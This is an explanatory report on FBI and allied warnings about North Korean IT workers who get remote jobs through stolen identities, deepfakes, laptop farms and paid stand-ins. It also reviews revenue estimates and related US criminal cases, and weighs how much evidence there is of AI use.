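# FBI warnings about North Korean IT workers using AI and deepfakes

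## How North Korean IT workers get remote jobs in the United States

North Korea earns foreign currency by placing programmers and other technical workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. American employers believe these workers are at home in another state, but they are in China, Russia or North Korea, and most of their salary goes to the North Korean government. Some workers also copy data or source code and demand money for not publishing it, which investigators call data extortion. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has warned employers about the scheme since 2022. Since 2024, its warnings have also covered artificial intelligence (AI), including deepfakes, which are video, images or audio made or altered, usually with AI, to show a person doing or saying something they did not.

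### Why North Korea does this

Between 2006 and 2017, the UN Security Council passed ten sanctions resolutions in response to six North Korean nuclear tests and a series of missile launches, according to a monitoring report posted by Japan's Foreign Ministry. Two of the 2017 resolutions bar UN member states from giving North Koreans new work permits without the UN's approval. They also required member states to send home, by December 22, 2019, the North Koreans already earning money on their territory. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker Threat*, argues that North Korea (the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, or DPRK) came to rely more on disguised IT workers as sanctions cut off its older sources of foreign currency.

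Programming suits North Korea because a team can do the work from inside the country, without a permit from a host government, and because it pays far better than the other jobs open to North Koreans abroad. The U.S. State Department, Treasury and FBI estimated in their first joint warning, *Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2022), that an IT worker overseas earns at least ten times as much as a North Korean in a factory or on a building site. They also traced most of the workers to organizations involved in weapons. The Munitions Industry Department, which controls the development and production of nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, sends most of those working abroad through its 313 General Bureau.

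North Korea spends the money on domestic building projects and consumer goods as well as weapons production, according to *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of eleven governments that tracks breaches of the UN sanctions. The security firm DTEX traced $1.97 million in payments through a sanctioned North Korean defence company between December 2025 and February 2026. It concluded that part of the revenue supports arms supplies to Russia, according to SC Media's *North Korea's IT worker scheme funds Russia's war effort, report finds* (2026).

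*Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025), an analysis published by 38 North, a website about North Korea, cautions against treating the workers only as a branch of the country's hacking programme, because that hides the financial reasoning that makes the scheme so persistent. Much of the time, a North Korean IT worker wants to keep the job, just as any other contractor does.

### The joint warning of May 2022

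On May 16, 2022, the State Department, Treasury and FBI published guidance on North Korean IT workers, who at the time typically sought freelance contracts. The guidance described thousands of workers, mostly in China and Russia, who bid for projects on freelance websites while posing as South Korean, Chinese, Japanese, Eastern European or US-based teleworkers. They hid their locations with virtual private networks (VPNs) and their identities with accounts that they rented or bought from real people. They mostly built ordinary products such as phone apps, games, websites and databases. But some had used their access to help North Korean hackers get into a client's network, and in one case developers took more than $50,000 from an American company in 30 small charges that the company did not notice.

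The agencies gave platforms and employers long lists of warning signs, such as one account logging in from several countries within a short time, or a developer asking for the laptop to be sent to an address that does not match the identity document. They advised employers to check degrees and past jobs directly with the institutions, hold video interviews, and use fingerprint or other biometric log-ins. They also warned that anyone who wilfully violates the sanctions faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million or twice the gain, whichever is greater.

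The 2022 guidance describes AI as something the workers build for clients, and it names Photoshop as the forgery tool. The agencies had also noticed that the workers preferred text chat to video calls. This made a video interview a sensible test, but it is a weaker one once an applicant can change the face on the screen.

### Advisories, indictments and pleas

The 2022 guidance and the FBI's later warnings are advisories, in which agencies report what they say they have observed. Advisories usually give few details of individual cases, so outsiders can rarely tell how often a trick is used or how the agency knows about it.

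An indictment is more specific, but its charges remain allegations until a plea or a verdict. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026) describes an indictment, not yet tested in court, alleging that two Americans helped a group of North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 US companies. In 2025, an Arizona woman pleaded guilty over a scheme that reached more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million, according to MSMT's account of the court documents. Her plea is good evidence of what happened in that scheme, but not of how common its methods are elsewhere.

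The Treasury can also decide on its own, without a trial, to freeze the assets of people it links to the scheme. It most recently did this to eight North Koreans and two Russians in October 2026 (Sokolin, 2026, *US sanctions 10 North Korean and Russian nationals*).

### One job from start to finish

Most of these jobs follow a similar course, which begins with obtaining an identity. Each team has a manager who makes sure that the workers have identity documents and payment accounts. Some identities are stolen, and others are bought or rented. MSMT describes Ukrainian brokers who offer a package of verified accounts on freelance, networking and payment sites for $120 to $160. Forgers then combine a real person's details with a photograph of the worker. AI can generate a portrait of someone who does not exist, so that no picture leads back to the worker. But it cannot supply the name and Social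 Security number that the worker generally needs to pass a background check and get onto an American payroll. Those belong to a real American, who may have sold them or may not know they are being used.

The workers then apply for jobs. A large language model, an AI system that writes text and code on request, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can produce a résumé and cover letter in fluent English within seconds. In July 2026 eleven governments issued a joint alert, the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which still lists clumsy machine translation as a warning sign but adds that language models may now make the profiles convincing. This step doesn't require anyone in the United States, and it doesn't strictly require AI either. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment*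 (2026) describes teams that pay freelancers in South Asia or West Africa to apply by hand to as many openings as they can. Workers can also fake their references. The security firm Mandiant found one worker in late 2024 who ran at least 12 personas and used some of them to vouch for others.

Some workers use deepfakes in job interviews. Face-swapping software replaces a person's face on camera with another, sometimes during a live call. The security firm ESET has found North Korean workers using it in video meetings to take on the face of the person they impersonate, according to Biometric Update. The result can be imperfect, and in June 2022 the FBI passed on employers' complaints, summarised by Cybersecurity Dive, about online applicants whose lip movements, coughs and sneezes did not match the sound.

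A worker can also get through an interview without a face swap. The forged driver's licence may already carry the worker's own photograph, or a paid stand-in can take the call. In May 2024, the FBI listed attending virtual interviews among the services of US-based helpers. Some employers also ask for a drug test or fingerprints. The teams have to hire someone to go in person for those, and by October 2026 the FBI was reporting that they did.

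Once the worker is hired, the company ships a laptop, and the North Korean team needs an American address to receive it. The address belongs to a facilitator, a person outside the team who helps it, knowingly or not, by hosting laptops, lending an identity, attending interviews or moving money. According to the FBI, the teams look for Americans under financial stress and give them a false story, for example that a Chinese developer needs a temporary presence in the United States. Some teams have threatened violence to keep a facilitator working. The facilitator plugs the laptop in at home and leaves it online, so that the employer sees an ordinary residential connection in the expected place. A home or office that hosts employers' laptops for these teams is called a laptop farm.

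A police raid on a large laptop farm can end many jobs at once, and the FBI has seen the teams respond by running more farms with fewer laptops at each. Greig reports that in Texas raids in September 2026, which fit this pattern, officers seized 187 laptops and other devices from more than 40 homes, an average of fewer than five per home. AI can't replace the facilitator at this step, because someone has to receive the laptop and keep it running.

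The worker controls the laptop from abroad with remote desktop software such as AnyDesk or TeamViewer. Alternatively, the facilitator attaches a KVM (keyboard, video, mouse) switch, a small device that lets the worker type and see the screen over the internet. The laptop then responds as if someone were sitting at it, and there is no remote desktop program for the employer to find. A language model can help the worker write code and messages to colleagues, and might let one person hold several jobs. The FBI reports that the teams also increasingly pass assignments to freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria for a fraction of the salary. It adds that most of the workers must record their screens so that their superiors can track their day. Company data therefore usually leaves the employer's control, even if no one plans to extort the employer.

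The worker's salary goes to a bank or payment account in the name of the borrowed identity, a facilitator or a shell company. The account holder keeps a share and sends the rest on, often through several countries and increasingly as cryptocurrency, which brokers turn into cash. A Vietnamese businessman converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025, including some earnings from IT work, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. AI might help forge the documents used to open an account, but the transfers depend on account holders and brokers, only some of whom need to be in the United States. The real owner of a stolen identity may learn of the job from the tax office. In the Arizona case, more than 70 Americans had false tax liabilities in their names.

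### How much the scheme earns

Governments have published several totals that do not all measure the same thing. The UN's panel of experts on North Korea gave a range in March 2024, reported in Radio Free Asia's *100,000 North Koreans work abroad, earning US$500 million a year*. The MSMT and the US Treasury have since given figures for 2024. The most recent total, in the MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), covers North Korean labourers abroad in general, including factory and construction workers.

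| Estimate from | Period | Whose earnings | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel, in Radio Free Asia | Per year, published 2024 | About 3,000 IT workers abroad and 1,000 at home | $250–600 million |
| MSMT, October 2025 | 2024 | IT workers worldwide | $350–800 million |
| U.S. Treasury, March 2026 | 2024 | IT worker schemes | Nearly $800 million |
| MSMT, September 2026 | 2025 | Overseas labourers generally | $450–800 million |

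The Treasury's figure of nearly $800 million is at the top of the range that the United States and ten other governments had published five months earlier for the same year. The low end of that range was less than half as much.

The range is wide partly because nobody can count workers who pose as other people. In 2023 the UN panel estimated that between 3,000 and 10,000 IT workers were abroad. For early 2025 MSMT gives 1,000 to 2,000 abroad and another 450 to 1,200 inside North Korea, and describes its country figures as conservative. It also reports that workers abroad earn about $10,000 a month on average and suggests that those at home may earn about the same. Multiplying these numbers gives roughly $175 million to $385 million a year, which only just reaches the lower part of MSMT's range. To bring in $800 million, the top of that range, 3,200 workers would have to earn an average of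 $250,000 each. The agencies wrote in 2022 that some individuals made more than $300,000 a year, but $250,000 looks high as an average, so either there are more workers than MSMT counted or the true total is well below $800 million.

It is also unclear whether published totals count what employers paid or only what reached the government. In October 2026 the FBI estimated that the North Korean government receives 85–90% of the revenue. If the Treasury's $800 million is gross pay, the government's share was about $680 million to $720 million. If it is already the government's share, employers paid about $890 million to $940 million. According to MSMT, half of a worker's income goes to the organisation that sent them, further cuts go to the government, superiors and partners, and the worker may keep as little as 5–10%. Facilitators and subcontracted freelancers also take fees, and it is unclear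 whether the published totals include these fees.

North Korea also has a separate hacking operation, to which MSMT attributes at least $1.19 billion in stolen cryptocurrency in 2024. That is more than the highest estimate for IT work that year. Some IT workers also steal cryptocurrency from their employers or help the hackers launder it.

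## What the FBI's advisories say about AI

The FBI publishes most of its warnings about North Korean IT workers through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime. The warnings are usually public service announcements, which are short notices to companies and the public. They contain little about AI, often no more than a sentence or two, so the exact wording matters.

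### Deepfake applicants and camera-shy workers

In June 2022, a month after the first joint guidance on North Korean IT workers, IC3 warned of a rise in complaints about people using deepfakes and stolen personal information to apply for remote jobs. The warning, *Deepfakes and Stolen PII Utilized to Apply for Remote Work Positions*, does not mention North Korea. The jobs were in programming, databases and other IT work, and some came with access to customers' personal data or company finances. Background checks had shown that some applicants' details belonged to other people.

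The evidence of deepfakes in these complaints was weaker than the title suggests. Employers had noticed voices that did not match the video, which the FBI described as "voice spoofing, or potentially voice deepfakes". A second person talking off camera would produce the same mismatch, and a bad connection might too. The jobs and stolen identities resemble the North Korean scheme, and some of the applicants may well have been part of it. However, the FBI did not say who the applicants were or how many complaints it had received.

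The FBI and other US and South Korean agencies issued the next update, *Additional Guidance on the Democratic People's Republic of Korea Information Technology Workers* (2023), in October 2023. It describes applicants who would not appear on camera, or whose appearance or location seemed inconsistent when they did. It also lists signs of cheating in interviews and coding tests, such as long pauses, eyes that moved as if reading, and answers that were wrong but sounded plausible. The guidance does not mention AI. ChatGPT had been public for almost a year, and these signs may well suggest a chatbot to a reader today, but an applicant reading out a colleague's answers would look much the same.

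The FBI's advisories recommended measures suited to applicants who avoided appearing on camera. They advised employers to ask applicants to hold an identity document up to the camera, to consider having them point the camera outside to show where they were, and to keep recordings of the interviews.

### AI enters the warnings

The FBI's advisories first mentioned AI in May 2024, in a list of eight services that people in the United States had provided to North Korean IT workers. One was help in purchasing and funding web services, "such as artificial intelligence models and background check programs". The FBI did not name the models or explain what the workers did with them. It also did not explain why the workers needed help, though an American name and payment card would be useful to anyone an AI company refuses to serve.

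None of the advice to employers in that announcement concerned AI. The FBI told them to listen for background noise that suggested a room full of people doing similar work, and to notice applicants who could not answer questions about where they were. It also recommended E-Verify, the government's online system for checking whether someone may work in the United States. E-Verify can expose an invented identity, but it may approve an applicant who uses the stolen identity of someone entitled to work.

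The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (January 2025) reports in a single sentence that the workers had used "artificial intelligence and face-swapping technology" in video job interviews to hide their identities. This claim is firmer than the one from 2022 because the FBI presents it as an observation of North Korean IT workers rather than a complaint about unknown applicants. But the FBI does not say how many interviews were involved, what software was used or whether the employers were fooled. It is also unclear what "artificial intelligence" covers besides face-swapping. It could mean an altered voice or a chatbot supplying answers.

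The sentence is part of the FBI's advice on checking applicants' identities. The FBI told employers to compare new applications with old ones, because the workers had reused phone numbers and email addresses on résumés for supposedly different people. It suggested asking "soft" questions about an applicant's home town or university, which are harder to prepare for than technical ones. It also told employers to check résumés for typos, although a language model can remove them in seconds.

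In July 2025 the FBI repeated its list of facilitators' services, including the unchanged line about AI models, and added a test for AI-generated video. It advised interviewers to ask applicants to wave a hand in front of their face, because this "may prompt a malfunction". The hand covers part of the face that the software has to follow. The FBI preferred in-person drug tests or fingerprinting, and suggested the hand test for companies that cannot meet an applicant.

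That month, the FBI also recommended saving images of applicants to compare with later meetings, because sometimes one person passes the interview and another does the job. Saved images would expose that switch, but they would be much less useful against a worker who used the same artificial face in every meeting.

### Data extortion

The January 2025 announcement mostly covers what happens after North Korean IT workers are hired. According to the FBI, the workers had stolen companies' data and source code and, once discovered, held it for ransom. In some cases they had published the code. They had also copied code repositories, which store a program's code and its history, to their own profiles on services such as GitHub and to personal cloud accounts. The FBI acknowledged that such copying is not uncommon among software developers. A copied repository is therefore weak evidence against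 any one employee, though it creates a large risk of theft.

The FBI added that workers could collect passwords and session cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to a website. With these, a worker could start a work session from a device the company does not control. The FBI described this as something workers could attempt, but it reported the ransom demands and the publication of code as things that had happened.

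In October 2023, the US and South Korean agencies had already listed threats to release source code unless the client paid more. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) quotes two further cases from a joint advisory of September 2026. One worker extorted a company over payment and published its source code online. Another, hired to maintain a website, defaced it and made it inaccessible.

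In the FBI's January 2025 account, the workers demand a ransom after they are discovered, when they are about to lose their salaries anyway. This fits 38 North's argument that most of these workers would rather keep the job.

The FBI linked AI to the interviews, not to the extortion. Stealing code does not require AI, because a developer needs access to the code for the job and can copy a repository with a single command. AI may have contributed indirectly by helping some of these workers get hired, but the FBI did not say this happened in any extortion case. Its technical advice is ordinary security practice. The FBI advises companies to restrict administrator rights and watch for data leaving through shared drives, cloud accounts and private repositories. It also advises them to look for software that lets a computer run several audio or video calls at once, presumably because this may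 be a sign that someone has more than one job.

### What the joint warnings added

Allied governments began to mention AI in their joint statements in August 2025. The *Joint Statement on North Korean Information Technology Workers*, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs made with the United States and South Korea, refers to workers who disguise themselves "by leveraging AI tools" and by cooperating with foreign facilitators, but gives no examples.

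Eleven governments issued a slightly more specific alert on July 31, 2026, which the FBI published. They counted "the integration of AI" among the increasingly sophisticated methods that workers use to hide their identities and expand their activities. They said that language models may make a profile convincing, and told employers to look for video feeds that seem manipulated or artificially generated and for faces that do not match the photo ID. They still listed a refusal to join video meetings as a warning sign.

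Clumsy English is one of the oldest warning signs of a North Korean IT worker, but employers can't conclude much from a contractor's English now that fluent English may come from a language model. Most of the other signs in the July 2026 alert don't depend on AI. They include several accounts opened with the same identity document, an account that stays logged in for unusually long periods, and a contractor who seems to be a different person at different times of day.

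The most detailed observation of AI in use came from Japan, in the joint advisory of September 18, 2026. Japanese police had dismantled a laptop farm for the first time and seen from the inside how the workers operated. Greig reports that workers interviewing for jobs used face-swapping software, text-to-speech software that gave them Japanese pronunciation, and AI translation tools. This is better evidence than an interviewer's impression of a strange video because it comes from an investigation of the workers themselves. The American announcements hardly mention the use of AI to overcome a language barrier. A worker who speaks little Japanese could, in principle, read a translation of each question and answer in a synthetic voice, and so get jobs with employers they could not otherwise work for.

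Most of that advisory concerns WaterPlum, a North Korean hacking group whose members pose as recruiters and persuade job seekers to download malware. Agencies from Japan, the United States, Australia and Germany found that the group had infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries, according to *Guidance Issued for North Korean Threat Actor* (Hale, 2026). The hackers often lure job seekers by claiming to represent AI companies.

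WaterPlum is a source of identities for the IT worker scheme. Other North Koreans have used documents stolen from its victims to get jobs, as Greig reports, and the same internet addresses turned up in WaterPlum's activity and in IT workers' applications to Japanese cryptocurrency companies. Some WaterPlum members also take on web development work.

### Paid people on camera

The FBI issued its next announcement on October 13, 2026, the same day that *FBI disrupts North Korean ‘laptop farm’ used to infiltrate US companies* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the Texas laptop seizures. According to the FBI, dozens of North Korean teams were hiring Americans and others for a growing range of tasks. They were paying people to stand in for the workers at interviews and meetings, to help verify fraudulent identities, or to give the workers access to social media and professional networking accounts with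 years of genuine activity.

The FBI said the teams made this change because paid helpers let them avoid improved detection, recover from police action and hold more jobs at the same time. It did not mention AI or deepfakes in its account of the helpers or in the accompanying advice to companies.

Tests for altered video don't catch a paid stand-in, because the face is real. Passing a hand in front of it reveals nothing, and the view from the window may show the right American street. If the same person attends every meeting, saved images will match too. The scheme is vulnerable in other ways, because the stand-in may know little about programming, wants money, and can talk to the police. The FBI did not claim that stand-ins had replaced face-swapping, and a team could easily use both. But an employer who screens only for deepfakes will miss the method that the FBI describes as growing.

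Subcontracting makes the workers even harder to recognise. If a freelancer in Pakistan or Nigeria does the work, the employer may find signs of an undisclosed contractor but no trace of North Korea. The FBI conceded that victims may struggle to see North Korea's involvement in such cases. It also said that, in its investigations over several years, North Korea was the only country to devote state-level organisation and nationwide technical talent to this kind of employment fraud. A company that uncovers a complex scheme therefore has reason to suspect North Korea, but not proof of who is behind any particular fake employee.

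### "Identity in depth" and false positives

In the October 2026 announcement, the FBI told companies that no single sign reliably identifies a North Korean IT worker. It recommended what it calls "identity in depth", after the cybersecurity principle of using several layers of defence. A company keeps checking identity throughout the employment, not just at the interview, and looks at signs in combination. For example, an employee might change bank accounts often, install remote desktop software and download programs unrelated to the job. Each of these can be innocent, but the combination justifies a closer look. The IT, personnel and security departments may each know about only one of the signs.

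Combining warning signs helps a company flag fewer honest applicants. Suppose that 20 of a company's 10,000 applicants are North Korean IT workers. A check that catches 90% of these workers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 18 workers and 499 honest applicants. If the company acts only when two such checks agree, and their errors are independent, it would flag about 16 workers and 25 honest applicants. Real errors are rarely independent, though. A legitimate contractor who travels a lot might log in from several countries, use remote desktop software and ask for a laptop at a new address, all because of the travel.

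Many of the warning signs also appear in ordinary remote work, a problem the FBI acknowledged. It warned that aggressive controls carry an unusually high risk of false positives, which could harm legitimate employees and screen out qualified applicants. It advised companies to review cases properly and keep adjusting their checks based on the results.

The FBI was particularly wary of "ban lists" and of filters for names associated with the workers. These names often belong to victims of identity theft. A company that blocks a name may reject the real person's job application, while the North Korean team moves on to another identity. The FBI suggested asking for a US passport or several forms of identification, or verifying the person live, and claimed only that such steps can "raise friction" for the workers.

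The governments that issued the July 2026 alert also warned that contracting with and paying North Korean IT workers may break the law in many countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, and may lead to financial penalties. They did not say whether an employer would be excused if it had made reasonable checks but was fooled by a convincing deepfake. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) argues that a company's exposure extends beyond sanctions and cybersecurity to recruiting, immigration compliance and contractor oversight. In its own announcements, the FBI mostly treats employers as victims and asks them to report what they find.

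### FaceStealer, a separate scheme

In November 2026 the FBI described another North Korean operation that uses other people's faces on video calls, this time to steal cryptocurrency rather than to get jobs. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026), a type of technical alert known as a FLASH, calls the scheme FaceStealer. The hackers take over someone's messaging account and invite that person's contacts to a fake Zoom or Teams meeting. There they play webcam footage secretly recorded from earlier victims, pretend that the sound has failed, and offer a "fix" that installs malware. They also record the new victim to use in the next call. The FBI put the thefts at more than $400 million over 18 months.

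The hackers had begun to make deepfakes of well-known people in the cryptocurrency industry from public photos and videos, but the FBI said the scheme still relied "overwhelmingly" on genuine recordings. The FBI attributed the deepfakes to "super intelligence (SI)", where its earlier documents had used the term AI. It may have adopted the term from a White House executive order on "super intelligence", which Nextgov had covered about six weeks before it published DiMolfetta's report. The FBI was describing ordinary deepfake production, and the fakes only had to be good enough to pass as webcam video. They mainly help the hackers by letting them impersonate people whose webcams they have never recorded.

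## What the criminal cases show

American prosecutors have described the scheme in detail, including the text messages and bank transfers behind a single job. AI appears in the indictments from Massachusetts, St. Louis and Georgia only as something real or fake companies offered customers. The North Korean IT workers in these cases got past identity checks by using forged documents and paying helpers.

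### The Massachusetts case

The most detailed case is against Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, two New Jersey men who hosted employers' laptops and have pleaded guilty. From about 2021 to October 2024, they and their partners used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. The jobs brought in over $5 million and cost the employers at least $3 million more in legal fees, network repairs and other losses.

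The Justice Department (2025) described the scheme job by job in an indictment filed in Boston in June 2025. It alleges that the manager of an IT company in North Korea told Kejia Wang to set up an American firm through which the manager's employees could get work. Kejia Wang registered Hopana Tech in January 2021 and later Tony WKJ, while Zhenxing Wang registered Independent Lab. The three firms had no staff. They let the workers pose as employees of American software firms and received the workers' pay in their accounts. In 2023 a payment company asked why another business was sending money to Tony WKJ in the name of "Wandee C.", a stolen identity. Kejia Wang replied that Tony WKJ had hired this engineer first and then outsourced the work. The indictment lists deposits totaling about $4.5 million from US employers into the three firms' accounts.

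The conspirators used an online background-check service to look up more than 700 Americans over two years, including 39 whose stolen identities they used in the scheme. They forged driver's licences, Social Security cards and passports that paired a real person's details with a photograph of the worker.

In December 2023, workers using two identities applied on the same day to a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. A third application followed in January. The contractor hired all three and sent their laptops to homes in New Jersey, New York and California. Kejia Wang texted the Californian host to switch the laptop on and send screenshots, but not to install remote-access software yet. Almost three weeks later, he had the host connect it to a KVM switch for remote control. The contractor fired the worker assigned that laptop in early April. By then, someone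 overseas had used the New Jersey laptop to download technical data protected by US arms export rules. The three identities had earned about $77,000 in wages.

One of them, "Lan Duc N.", had been on the payroll of a Massachusetts semiconductor distributor until two weeks before applying to the contractor. Workers could therefore use the same stolen identity for one job after another.

In April 2026 a federal judge sentenced Kejia Wang to 108 months in prison and Zhenxing Wang to 92 months, and ordered them to forfeit a total of $600,000. According to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, Kejia Wang supervised at least five other facilitators, who together hosted hundreds of computers. The other eight defendants were still at large.

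The indictment lists 14 methods, from stealing identities to moving the money abroad, and none of them involves AI. It mentions AI only to describe the defence contractor's business, as do the Justice Department's June 2025 announcement of the charges and its announcement of the sentences.

### St. Louis: fake companies, stand-ins and extortion

In December 2024 a grand jury in St. Louis indicted 14 North Koreans who allegedly worked for two sanctioned companies, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia. They are charged with conspiring to violate sanctions and to commit wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft, and eight are also charged with aggravated identity theft. The State Department offered up to $5 million for information about them and the companies.

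According to the Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America v. Jong Song Hwa* (2024), the two companies had at least 130 IT workers and earned at least $88 million between 2017 and 2023. Their leader expected each worker to bring in at least $10,000 a month, and managers held "socialism competitions" with prizes for the top earners. If 130 people had worked for the whole six years, $88 million would come to about $9,400 each per month, which is close to the quota.

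The Justice Department had been acting against this group for two years. It seized 17 of the group's website domains in October 2023 and another 12 in May 2024, going by the totals in its *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* and an earlier announcement. The sites advertised nonexistent American IT firms, which the workers named as former employers. Some of these firms claimed to help clients with AI. The St. Louis indictment mentions AI only once, when it describes the website of one such firm, Next Nets, which claimed to specialise in cloud computing and artificial intelligence.

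The websites were crude. The Justice Department quotes the line "Nor, moreover, is there anyone who loves pain because it is pain", which is a translation of the Latin passage behind "lorem ipsum", the placeholder text in website templates. A team that had a language model write its websites would probably not have left this line in, but that is weak evidence about how the group did the rest of its work.

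The indictment describes falsified driver's licences, one of which carried a stolen name and the photograph of a defendant, Sok Kwang Hyok. Neither the indictment nor the Justice Department's announcement mentions AI-generated documents or deepfakes. However, SecurityWeek's *Fake IT Workers Funneled Millions to North Korea, DOJ Says* listed "deepfake identities" among the workers' tactics and reported that the indictment described "AI-generated credentials".

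According to the indictment, the group paid people to attend video interviews. An American identified as A.P. agreed in 2019 to appear under a stolen name for at least $100 per interview. In October 2021, A.P. interviewed with an Iowa streaming company under one name and, six days later, with an Oregon software company under another. Even if both companies had saved a picture of their applicant, they might not have noticed that it was the same person, because neither had the other's picture.

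The Oregon company hired the second persona, and the workers agreed to pay A.P. about $1,000 a week to keep up the impersonation. Over the four-month job, this would come to roughly $18,000 of the $59,000 the company paid. A team that could replace A.P. with face-swapping software would keep much more of the salary, which is a good reason to try it. But A.P. could also talk normally with the employer in a real American's voice.

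The indictment also describes three cases of extortion, each of which began after the employer had ended the job:

- The Oregon company refused to pay $10,000 in March 2022. Two days after the demand, the worker posted its proprietary information online, causing hundreds of thousands of dollars in losses and damage.
- A Texas staffing firm discovered that its worker was secretly subcontracting the job. It refused a demand for about $2,200, and the worker published its information.
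- A religious nonprofit in Indiana dismissed a worker after 15 days. The worker demanded pay for the last period and posted the nonprofit's source code. The nonprofit paid $2,730 the same day, and the worker took the code down.

These demands look more like attempts to get a last payment out of a lost job than a separate line of business.

### Facilitators in other cases

The best-known facilitator is Christina Chapman of Arizona. Prosecutors announced conspiracy charges against her in May 2024, accusing her of helping to steal the identities of more than 60 Americans, and called the case the largest of its kind they had charged, according to JURIST's *US prosecutors unveil charges against individuals in North Korea IT worker fraud* (2024). She pleaded guilty in 2025 and received a 102-month prison sentence that July.

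A Maryland case announced the same day shows that a single identity check, even a careful one, can miss someone else doing the job. In March 2023 the chief executive of a US company checked Minh Phuong Vong's passport and driver's licence on a video call. They matched because Vong was their real holder. According to the criminal complaint, a North Korean-born developer who claimed to live in China had attended an earlier interview, and later appeared at work meetings as Vong.

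In January 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged two North Koreans, a Mexican and two Americans with a scheme that won work from at least 64 US companies between 2018 and 2024. The charges include wire fraud, money laundering and conspiracy to transfer false identification documents. Ten of the companies paid at least $866,255 in total, according to the Justice Department's *Two North Korean Nationals and Three Facilitators Indicted*. The workers used forged US passports, among other documents. One of the Americans, Erick Ntekereze Prince, pleaded guilty to wire fraud conspiracy in November 2025. The other American was then awaiting trial, and the Mexican defendant was in the Netherlands awaiting extradition.

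Prince's plea was one of five that the Justice Department announced that month. The five defendants' schemes together affected more than 136 US companies and earned North Korea over $2.2 million. Three of the defendants were Americans who lent their identities to workers abroad and hosted laptops between 2019 and 2022. One of them, Alexander Paul Travis, was on active duty in the US Army and received at least $51,397. Travis and another of the three also took drug tests for the workers, so in-person testing had already failed in at least one scheme by the end of 2022. The FBI still preferred an in-person drug test to a video check in July 2025.

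The fifth, a Ukrainian named Oleksandr Didenko, sold stolen American identities that workers used to get jobs at 40 companies. He received a 60-month sentence, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme*.

The October 2026 charges in Ohio cover 14 people and include wire fraud conspiracy, money laundering conspiracy and aggravated identity theft, in a scheme that ran from about 2019 to July 2025. Police have arrested the two American defendants, and the rest remain at large, according to The Hacker News' *U.S. Shuts Down Over 40 Laptop Farms* (2026). The article describes the usual arrangement of false identities, laptops in facilitators' homes and American bank accounts, along with a shell company called Dark Falls.

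The Justice Department (2026) announced these charges together with the Texas laptop seizures. It is unclear whether the raids uncovered the $3 million scheme, as Otto (2026) suggests in *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme*, because the department did not answer when Greig asked whether the two were linked. The 187 seized devices therefore can't safely be counted as evidence in the Ohio case.

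### The Georgia cryptocurrency thefts

Most of these workers wanted a salary, but four North Koreans charged in Georgia in June 2025 allegedly used their jobs to steal. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. Kim Kwang Jin* (2025) describes a team that worked together in the United Arab Emirates. Two of its members got jobs at a blockchain company in Atlanta and a virtual token company in Serbia, and one recommended a third member for a job at the Serbian company.

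In January 2022, the owner of the Serbian company wanted proof of identity before giving the developer "Bryan Cho" more access to its cryptocurrency. Jong Pong Ju, who was using that name, sent a video of himself holding a fraudulent Malaysian driver's licence and stating the name and the date. Seventeen days later, he transferred away about $175,000. In March, his colleague Kim Kwang Jin changed the code controlling two of the Atlanta company's funds and took about $740,000.

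The following year, the FBI and its partners advised employers to ask applicants to hold an identity document up to the camera. Jong passed a very similar test by showing his own face and a forged identity card. Prosecutors charged the four defendants with wire fraud and money laundering offences, and all four were at large when the indictment became public.

### What silence about AI can show

Prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone used AI. They can prove wire fraud by showing a scheme to obtain money through false statements, using electronic communications, and identity theft by showing that someone unlawfully used a real person's details. A forged licence is evidence of both crimes, whether the forger used an image editor or an AI model. Kejia Wang's bank transfers to a laptop host, with notes such as "NY November Laptops", are much easier to explain to a jury than the software used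 to fake a face on a video call.

The cases also draw heavily on evidence from the American side of the scheme. Since March 2024, the Justice Department and FBI have run an initiative that prioritizes finding laptop farms and prosecuting their hosts. A search of a host's home can turn up employers' laptops, KVM switches and messages from the team abroad. It is much less likely to turn up face-swapping software, which would normally run on the worker's computer overseas. If a worker asked a chatbot to write a résumé, the AI company may have a record of it, but the host probably doesn't.

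The dates also limit what can be inferred when a criminal case doesn't mention AI or deepfakes. ChatGPT became public in November 2022, and the FBI first reported face-swapping by North Korean IT workers in January 2025.

| Case | Alleged or admitted conduct | Mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia thefts | December 2020 to October 2022, including laundering | None in the indictment |
| Three American identity lenders | September 2019 to November 2022 | None in the announcement |
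| St. Louis | April 2017 to March 2023 | A fake company's claimed specialty |
| Florida | April 2018 to August 2024 | None in the announcement |
| Massachusetts | 2021 to October 2024 | A defence contractor's business |

The first two cases provide almost no evidence of how workers use AI today. The lack of any mention of AI in the Massachusetts case is somewhat more informative because several of the jobs began in 2023 and 2024, but it is still weak evidence that the workers didn't use a language model to prepare applications or answer questions.

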